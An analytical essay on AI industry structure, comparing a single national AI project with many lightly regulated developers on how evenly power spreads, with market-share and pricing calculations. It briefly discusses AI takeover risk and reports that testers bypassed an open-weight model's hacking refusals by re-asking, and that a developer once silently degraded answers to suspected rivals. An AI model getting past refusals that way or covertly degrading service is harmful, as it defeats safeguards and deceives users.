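# Would many lightly regulated AI developers spread power more evenly than one national project?

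## The claim and what an even spread of power means

A handful of companies train nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. People have debated since at least 2024 whether the US government should leave that work to them or take it over. That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as a sign that the US government may seek more control.

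Much of the debate over whether to have one national AI project is about safety and China. Part of it is about whether many lightly regulated companies would spread power more evenly among people, companies and states than a single government-run project would. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they labelled a rough research note, tentatively argued that they would. Barnett and Scher replied five months later in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They judged the net effect on power unclear.

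### The two arrangements

In a light-touch regime, private companies build advanced AI and the government intervenes little in their decisions. In a national project, a single government-led effort does all of a country's most advanced AI development. Barnett and Scher distinguish the two by whether chief executives and boards or government officials run AI development. Under their light-touch regime, the US government might still require security measures against theft, regulate to slow a race between companies, or buy AI for military and cyber use much as it buys from defence contractors. Under their national project, the government could merge all the domestic frontier developers (the organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) or back one of them.

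Both are simplified models that no real country has to match. Barnett and Scher call their scenarios illustrative and expect some mixture, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* treats one project under direct government control as the extreme end of a spectrum. People also disagree about where to draw the line between the two. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, a commenter on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* argued that development is already effectively centralised if a central body decides who may train which models, and when. A co-author replied that they count development as centralised only when a single project does all the pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. By that definition, a country with five developers and a strict licensing office still has five projects.

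A country can shift from one type towards the other. Barnett and Scher described the world in May 2025 as largely light-touch, but thought it could not stay that way because they expect governments to step in once AI strongly affects national security.

### The argument and the reply

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if the government merged the Western developers into one, or shut down all but the leader. The remaining developer would have no rival at home, have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and be closer to the president. From this, their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. Their overall view, which they put ahead of this guess, is that nobody can yet say whether centralising would be good or bad.

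They list seven ways they might be wrong. Several concern security and the race with China, but some bear directly on the claim about power. Someone might design a single project with robust checks and a duty to sell access widely, in which case centralising would concentrate power only a little more. Or centralising might be inevitable, in which case the comparison would not matter. They are sceptical of designed checks because a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, whereas a national project would sell access only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse once they had enough power. They have seen no plan that comes near to solving this. Even so, they think good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do from each other.

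A footnote to the essay describes how a single project could leave power more evenly spread between states. Suppose American companies, left alone, would pull so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, while a merged and more bureaucratic project would move slowly enough for China to keep up. The essay gives this case little weight because it depends on so many assumptions. The argument for several developers is also not an argument for as many as possible. A defender of the essay in the LessWrong discussion, having grown more worried about racing, later wrote that two projects are probably better than one overall, and two probably better than six.

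Barnett and Scher, who write for MIRI's Technical Governance Team and not for the institute as a whole, give the power question one paragraph in a long research agenda. They grant that a light-touch world has more AI projects and so might distribute power more evenly, but they raise two doubts. First, economic inequality looks likely to become massive on the current path, even with several developers. Second, having several developers may make power grabs less likely but does not rule them out, because people who want to seize power would still have asymmetric tools such as extortion.

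Neither doubt is about the difference between having many developers and having one. Inequality could rise just as sharply with one developer as with five, and a bad actor could resort to extortion in either case. Reversing Hadshar and Davidson's ranking would require showing that inequality or extortion gets worse with more developers, and the MIRI paragraph contains no argument for that. Still, if most of the unevenness in a world full of AI comes from owners of capital pulling further ahead of workers, or from threats that any determined group can make, then changing the number of developers may change the overall distribution only slightly.

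### MIRI's risk ratings

The same agenda has a table in which Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on four risks. One of the risks is bad lock-in, by which they mean that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, for example a stable global authoritarian regime. Their ratings for the two arrangements are these:

| Risk | National project | Light-touch regime |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control over AI | High | High |
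| Misuse by malicious or careless actors | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Mid |
| Bad lock-in | High | Mid |

The other two scenarios are a coordinated international halt and a standoff in which states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. Both are rated "Mid" for lock-in, so the national project is the only one of the four rated "High".

That is compatible with the statement that the net effect on power is unclear, because lock-in is one extreme outcome and power can be spread unevenly without it. For example, four AI companies and their shareholders could own almost everything in a country while none of the four could dictate to the others. Power there would be very uneven, but no one would have locked anything in. So a person can think a national project is more likely to end in permanent dictatorship and still be unsure which arrangement would give ordinary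 people more say if no dictator takes over.

A light-touch regime doesn't rule out the extreme outcome either. Barnett and Scher think it could plausibly end with a single actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together, and then imposing control over AI development on everyone else. Their ratings are coarse, derived mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios and not from probabilities. On the worst outcome, the ratings agree in direction with Hadshar and Davidson's guess.

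### If people control the AI

Concentrated power is a danger only if it stays with the humans who built the AI. If it passes to the AI, the number of companies that were close behind hardly matters. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that the whole case against centralising therefore depends on a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field, and they admit that they have not modelled how that risk trades off against concentrated power. One of them replied that a higher estimate would still not settle the question in favour of centralising, since a national project might intensify the race with China, while regulation could calm a race among Western companies.

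The objection substantially weakens the verdict that centralising is bad all things considered. It does less to weaken the narrower claim about evenness, which can still stand in conditional form. If people keep control of AI systems, several developers would spread that control more widely than one. Barnett and Scher, who regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, rate that risk "High" under both arrangements, so it does not favour either one in their table.

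### Companies and governments both concentrate power

Some writers doubt that the choice between companies and government is the one that matters. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that very powerful AI threatens to concentrate power in a few very large companies, in governments that use it to entrench themselves, in the AI systems, or in "some unholy mix" of these, and that most of humanity loses control in every case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that companies build on advantages in data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), while states build on surveillance and automated administration, and that individuals end up with less agency either way.

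Aguirre grants that competition often prevents monopoly, lowers costs and lets rivals monitor one another, but he says it also pressures developers to skimp on safety. His first remedy is not to build AGI at all. He then proposes public or non-profit AI development, payment to the people whose data trains the models, public funds that hold shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. These measures change who owns AI and whom it serves, and a country could adopt most of them whether it had one developer or many.

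Both arrangements concentrate power, and which does so more depends partly on how concentrated it is already. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, describes power in AI as already heavily concentrated and the merger as reducing the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. If that is roughly right, the alternative to a national project is a few strong companies rather than many developers.

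### Four things "more even" can mean

People who disagree about this question don't all measure the spread of power in the same way. The simplest measure is the number of centres of power, meaning people or bodies that can act, or block others, without anyone else's permission. Hadshar and Davidson illustrate this with a diagram. When there are several projects, each company's circle overlaps the government's, and there are several independent centres. A single project sits inside the government's circle, which leaves fewer centres. Size doesn't affect the count, so a company with 2 per cent of the market and a company with 80 per cent are one centre each, as long as each can act alone.

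To measure evenness among the developers themselves, one can use the effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five developers with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent are about as concentrated as 3.5 equal developers would be. This figure is one divided by the sum of the squared shares (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.285). If each developer had 20 per cent, it would be exactly 5, and if the leader had 80 per cent and the other four had 5 per cent each, it would be about 1.5. The result depends a good deal on what the shares measure. Revenue is fairly easy to observe, but a developer that keeps its best model for its own use may have a much larger share of the world's AI ability than of AI revenue.

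Market shares also don't show whether anyone can stop the strongest developer. A company with 40 per cent of the market that a court can break up is less of a threat than a project with 30 per cent that answers to nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. MIRI's point about extortion also applies, since rival developers do little to help the target of a threat if none of them can block it.

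A single project can in principle still let other members block its strongest one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches a project with nine founding countries, in which the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so the other members could block the United States. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. It is uncertain whether this veto would hold once the project had superhuman AI, and the note lists concentration of power as a main hesitation about the plan when comparing it with well-regulated private development.

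Then there is the share left to everyone else: workers, customers, small firms, countries with no frontier developer. Suppose a society has 100 units of power in all. Three developers with 20 units each take 60 and leave the public 40. One project with 30 leaves the public 70. Among developers the three-company world is the more even, with an effective number of 3 against 1, and its largest holder is smaller too, at 20 units against 30. The public is still much worse off in it. (Seventy units scattered over millions of people may count for less in a showdown than 30 in one pair of hands, which is a reason to keep an eye on the largest holder as well.)

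Those numbers are made up, and others would favour the companies just as easily, such as three developers with 10 units each against a project with 60. The public's share depends on how much the developers take in total, which can't be worked out from the number of developers alone. Aguirre's complaint and MIRI's doubt about inequality are both about this share. Hadshar and Davidson also address it, with a bar chart that gives the rest of the world a taller bar under several projects than under one. The difference rests on a prediction that rival developers would sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money.

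## How competition would widen access to AI

The prediction that competing developers would give the public better access to AI comes from ordinary economics. Suppose two companies sell models of about the same ability, and one of them finishes a better model in January. If it holds that model back until June and its rival releases an equally good one in March, customers have three months to switch. The first company would lose revenue it needs for its next round of compute, so it has a reason to release in January. For the same reason, it can't charge much more than its rival or sell a deliberately weakened version. A national project with no domestic rival could delay release indefinitely.

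In the Forethought essay, Hadshar and Davidson call this incentive very strong. They think losing it would matter a great deal because they have in mind future systems that would let people shape their own lives far more than anyone can now. The incentive depends on a rival being close behind and willing to sell, and on the company needing the customers' money.

### A worked example

Economists often describe competition among a few sellers with the Cournot model, in which each seller decides how much to sell and the total determines the price. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit, such as a month's use of an AI model, costs 20 to supply.

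A seller that offers one more unit earns the price minus 20 on it, but also lowers the price by 1 on every unit it already sells. A lone seller stops at 40 units and a price of 60, because the gain on another unit (60 − 20 = 40) then equals the loss on the 40 units it already sells. Three sellers sell more in total, because each ignores the loss its extra sales cause the other two. They stop at 20 units each, or 60 in total, and the price is 40. In general, n sellers charge (100 + 20n)/(n + 1).

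The users' surplus is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, added up over all units. With this demand, it equals half the square of the quantity.

| Seller | Price | Units sold | Users' surplus | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One profit-maximising seller | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Three competing sellers | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Five competing sellers | about 33 | about 67 | about 2,222 | about 178 |
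| One public project selling at cost | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few rivals. Going from one seller to three adds 1,000 to the users' surplus, and going from three to five adds only about 422. The benefit also depends on the sellers actually competing. If the three agreed to act as a single seller, they could raise the price back to 60 and earn about 533 each instead of 400.

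### Would a public project charge the monopoly price?

The last row of the table gives the obvious reply to the access argument. A government doesn't have to maximise profit, and a national project that sold at cost would serve users better than any number of profit-making companies. It could even sell below cost and let taxpayers pay for the training.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a national project might do only the pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. In the worked example, this competition would remove the companies' markup but not the project's. If the project charged the companies 60 a unit, users would pay at least 60. How much of the benefit reached the public would still depend on the project's leaders.

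This is why they trust a company's need for sales more than a project's policy of sharing. The argument is good as long as developers depend on sales for their income, though it may exaggerate the contrast. A legal duty to sell, enforced by courts, is harder to drop than an official's promise. A company's need for sales can also fade if investors will fund it without them or if it can earn more by using its best model itself than by renting it out.

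### What has happened to prices

AI providers charge mostly by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Token prices alone can mislead, because newer models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks the cost of running whole benchmarks (standard tests of ability) between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

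One estimate of how much competition has lowered AI prices compares all models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. Many firms can host the same open-weight model, so none can add much of a markup, and its price should fall only as chips and algorithms improve. On a test of hard science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year among all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. On competition mathematics, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. Dividing the first figure by the second on each test suggests that shrinking markups cut prices by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 a year, compared with about 3 for better algorithms. The error ranges overlap on both tests, so the true effect of competition on markups could be small.

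That method can miss some of what rivalry does. Competition may have hurried the algorithmic progress along, and it also affects how much of a saving reaches users. If the unit cost in the worked example falls from 20 to 2, the lone seller cuts its price only from 60 to 51, while five sellers cut theirs from 33 to 18. (This result relies on the straight-line demand in the example. With some other demand curves a monopolist's price would fall in proportion to its costs.)

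Companies with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, hardly compete on price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Most closed models there never changed price after launch, and their successors often launched at about the same price. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured ability, yet their share of tokens always stayed below 30 per cent. The closed companies competed on quality instead. A leading model typically kept the top spot for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. So customers of the top companies have mostly got a better model for the same money. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups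 and programmers, so other buyers may behave differently.

Prices have fallen fastest for the cheapest models. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of a token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but showed almost no trend for flagship models. A pricing model in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* offers one reason. In that model, when a cheap open-weight competitor arrives, the users who value AI least switch to it and those who value it most stay, so a closed company does best by cutting prices for the users in between.

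Meanwhile, the best performance is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a benchmark on the top-scoring model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each further gain took so much more computation. They warn that only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to afford the best models. If power depends on having AI roughly as good as the strongest actors have, the headline price falls for last year's level of ability matter much less than they seem to.

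### How far behind the free alternatives are

Open-weight models also matter to the access argument because people who have copies can keep using them, whatever the developer later decides.

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average about as good as the best model of any kind from four months earlier, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On a stricter test, the lag was six months. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch AI gives two reasons why such figures may be too low. Closed companies don't release all their best models, and open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones.

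*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is a matter of months on all these measures, and it isn't clearly shrinking.

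For many jobs, a delay of months makes little difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar cyber ability, on tasks that both solved every time. It calculated that each task cost $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude.

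Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, are all Chinese, so a merger of American developers would not close them. Under a US national project, people could still use their models, which are some months behind, unless the government banned them. A project that tried to charge the monopoly price would lose every customer for whom such a model was good enough, so the table's contrast between 800 and 1,800 overstates how much users would lose from a merger. However, some developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If the project sold nothing to the public, they would have less to copy, and the lag might grow.

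### How many people use AI

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November. Just over 100 million of them, about one in twelve, pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

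AI use is very uneven across the world. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, including 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) put the share at 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South in the second half of 2025, and found that the gap was widening.

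These numbers fit the access argument, since use spread this far while several companies competed for users. They can't confirm it, because there is no national project to compare them with, and a government could also offer a chatbot for free. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the period, so a person who tried a free chatbot once counts the same as an engineer who uses the best model all day.

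### The models that companies hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

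Anthropic had several rivals but chose not to sell its best model, Mythos Preview. Under the access argument, competition should prevent this. The rivals did limit the effect, because customers whom Anthropic turned away could buy another very strong model within weeks. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as available to outside developers from 23 April. The two models aren't necessarily equal, but that April both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded.

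For most of what the model class could do, Anthropic's own restriction lasted only about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to ordinary users, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders can't tell whether competition hurried this along, though the timing fits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Anthropic's two newest products as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, so Anthropic still chooses who gets the most dangerous abilities.

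An Axios report of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, is more troubling for the access argument. According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

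Competition pushes a company to release a model only if a competitor would otherwise win its customers. If all the leading developers hold back, none loses customers to the others, and users are in much the same position as customers of the three sellers who agreed to charge 60. Shared fears about safety would be enough to cause this without any agreement. The developers can still use the withheld models themselves, for example to speed up their research, so the public could fall further behind them even as the products on sale improve. Axios's account is based on employees' statements and doesn't quantify the gap, and Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag exclude withheld models.

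Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. This would address the problem directly, but a government that imposed it would be moving away from light regulation. They also fear that a group with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to seize power. A national project would have the same safety reasons for holding a model back and no domestic rival to lose ground to by waiting, so it would probably withhold at least as much. Still, the two arrangements differ least in access to the most capable models, where access matters most for power.

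### Access that the seller can withdraw

Most people who use advanced AI rent access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and defended it on safety grounds. The developer can vet users, monitor what they ask for, limit how often they ask, ban them, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. With GPT-3, an early example, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

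The access that customers gain from competition is useful but insecure. Shevlane draws on a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to argue that even unrestricted access to an AI model gives a person only the freedom to use it, with no power over how other people use it or over the rules that everyone lives under. He adds that wide access often helps people who are already powerful. If every shop sold modern handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee who can buy workplace surveillance software can't use it to monitor the boss.

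Access to AI is a much worse measure of power for some uses than for others. Surveillance and policing tools mostly help people who already have authority over others. But a tenant can get good legal advice from a cheap model, and a small firm can use one to write its own software, without having any such authority. This gives the tenant some independence from the landlord and the firm some independence from its suppliers.

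If several developers offer models of similar quality, a customer cut off by one can switch to another, whereas under a single national project it would have to fall back on an open-weight model some months behind. This is probably the clearest way that having more sellers gives users more power, although switching may be harder than it sounds. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and that most of the others did over 90 per cent of their work on a single model. Having more sellers also doesn't help a customer that all of them refuse, as might happen to a small security firm that wants a model without cyber safeguards.

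Customers sometimes don't know they have lost anything. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Competition can't correct a practice like this while it stays secret, because customers don't leave over a fault they can't see. The policy also targeted potential rivals, hindering paying customers from using the model to become independent of Anthropic while allowing almost any other use.

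Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks AI is drifting towards a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and which lines of it are acceptable. Universities that produced much of the underlying science now have little access to the best systems. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he argues that secrecy is a poor defence, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, though he admits that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

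The case for restriction starts with the irreversibility of publishing a model. As AISI points out, the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, ban them or recall the copies, and people who have the parameters can often remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. A delay between the best closed models and their open-weight equivalents gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use such a delay in Project Glasswing, which would have been pointless if the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on the first day.

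Konwinski's comparison with medicine and aviation is weaker for published models than for research in general, because an airline can ground a faulty aircraft but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. He isn't asking for openness at all costs, though, and a commons could give known researchers access to models without letting the public download them. A person could therefore accept both his argument and AISI's, and the remaining dispute would be over who decides which people get access. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, which would not require merging any companies. Under a light-touch regime the companies set them, as Anthropic did when it picked the members of Project Glasswing.

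## How many developers would remain and how far ahead one could get

Customers gain from competition only while at least one rival stays in business and close behind the leader, and light regulation doesn't guarantee either condition. Training costs may leave room for only a few developers, and one of them may get far ahead of the others.

### Why the market has room for only a few

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all the customers more cheaply than two or more could. This usually happens where a firm must spend a lot before it sells anything but little on each extra customer, as with water pipes. Frontier AI is somewhat like this. A developer pays for research and training once, whether a thousand people or a billion use the model, so two developers with equally good models have paid twice for much the same thing. The likeness is only partial because every answer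 also takes computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest for running models for users.

A developer can stay in the market if its revenue, after the cost of serving its customers, covers its fixed cost of research and training. So there is room for n developers if

R(n) ≥ n × F

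where F is the fixed cost of each developer and R(n) is what all n earn together after serving their customers. R(n) gets smaller as n grows, because competitors push prices down.

The Cournot example in the previous section, in which a lone seller earned 1,600 and three sellers earned 400 each, left out training costs. If each seller must also spend 300 on training, only three can cover that cost, because a fourth would bring earnings down to 256 each. If training costs 1,000, only one seller survives, because two would earn about 711 each.

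In an appendix to their Forethought essay, Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but they doubt that it will fall to one. They argue that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. The worked example shows that this rule can wrongly predict room for two developers. With a training cost of 750, a single seller earns more than double that, but two sellers would each earn 711 and lose money. The rule is more reliable when rivals compete mainly on quality rather than price, as the makers of closed models have tended to do.

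They give three more reasons why more than one developer could remain. A free market can keep two developers going even where one would cost society less, because nobody is in charge of removing the duplication. Competition may also speed up innovation enough to offset the cost of duplicated training. Finally, antitrust law puts strong pressure on monopolies by default. Antitrust is probably the best protection against a merger of the leaders, but it does much less to keep a rival from running out of money.

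The fixed cost of staying at the frontier also depends partly on how much the leader chooses to spend, and the leader will usually spend more when the market grows. If customers' demand and the cost of a competitive model both quadruple, the market has room for no more developers than before. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing to go public, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments of all kinds at roughly $800 billion.

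Revenue figures suggest that the market can roughly support the present field of developers, but not one twice as large. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), that every dollar spent on developing models in 2026 is generating $1.70 of revenue. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the amounts behind that ratio, which are $102.5 billion a year spent on model development and $176.8 billion spent by businesses on using AI. The ratio overstates what the developers have available, because only $122.7 billion of the $176.8 billion goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they have to pay for serving customers out of it. It also understates their revenue by leaving out consumers, who bring in about half of OpenAI's.

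The average also hides big differences between companies. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter as 11 per cent. The market may still have room for OpenAI, since investors look at what it might earn later, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But one of the two strongest independent developers depends on investors' money to stay at the frontier.

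### Concentration in 2026

The effective number of developers (one divided by the sum of squared shares) differs a great deal with what the shares measure.

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic received 55 per cent of business spending on APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31 and Google 9, which makes an effective number of about 2.4. APIs are the connections through which a company's own software calls a developer's model. The year before, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent, and the effective number was about 3.5. Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so its estimate of Anthropic's share deserves some caution. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found a different order in an August survey that asked businesses which platform they mainly used to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Of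 the 162 businesses that named one, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic.

Revenue figures don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is larger, or by how much. Anthropic counts all sales that cloud companies make on its behalf as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of sales through some of its partners, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

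Compute is more evenly spread. Epoch AI estimated how much the five best-equipped American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.62 million. That gives an effective number of about 4.5 developers. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, which might have had between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that the data so far cover only the largest US developers, so Chinese developers are missing.

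Suppliers of chips and cloud services can be more concentrated than their customers. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5 per cent, with Google a distant second. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon has 26 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, followed by many small providers.

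| What the shares measure | Date | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | about 3.5 |
| Business spending on model APIs | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | about 2.4 |
| Main platform for AI agents | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | about 5 |
| Compute used by five US developers | end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | about 4.5 |
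| AI chips shipped, by designer | late 2025 | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5% | about 2.1 |
| Cloud services | third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 7.4 |

(The figure for agent platforms is rough, because it depends on how the remaining third of the answers divide.)

The cloud figure includes ordinary storage and hosting, so it makes AI infrastructure look more open than it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American companies with the largest data centres, own most AI chips. Their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent.

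Open-weight models widen the field less than their growing use might suggest. Menlo found that their share of the tokens American businesses use rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. Kimi accounts for 61 per cent of that spending, DeepSeek for 15 and GLM for 11. This is about as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.4 developers, the same figure as for all models.

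Compute may not stay so widely spread. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) models a case in which they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. The calculation is only an illustration, and Epoch AI doubts that spending on chips can keep growing that fast. But the trend is towards fewer, larger developers, and API spending has already shifted towards them.

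A merger of the five American developers would reduce every count of developers to one, or close to it, and give a single organization about 3.5 times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if the market is heading for two or three developers, a merger would still reduce their number substantially, though by less than in a market of ten.

### Who stands behind each company

Counting companies treats each as separate and doesn't consider who controls it. Neither habit is safe here.

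OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. OpenAI has also signed cloud contracts with Amazon and Google, so Google rents chips to both companies while competing with them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay another competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI), up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre.

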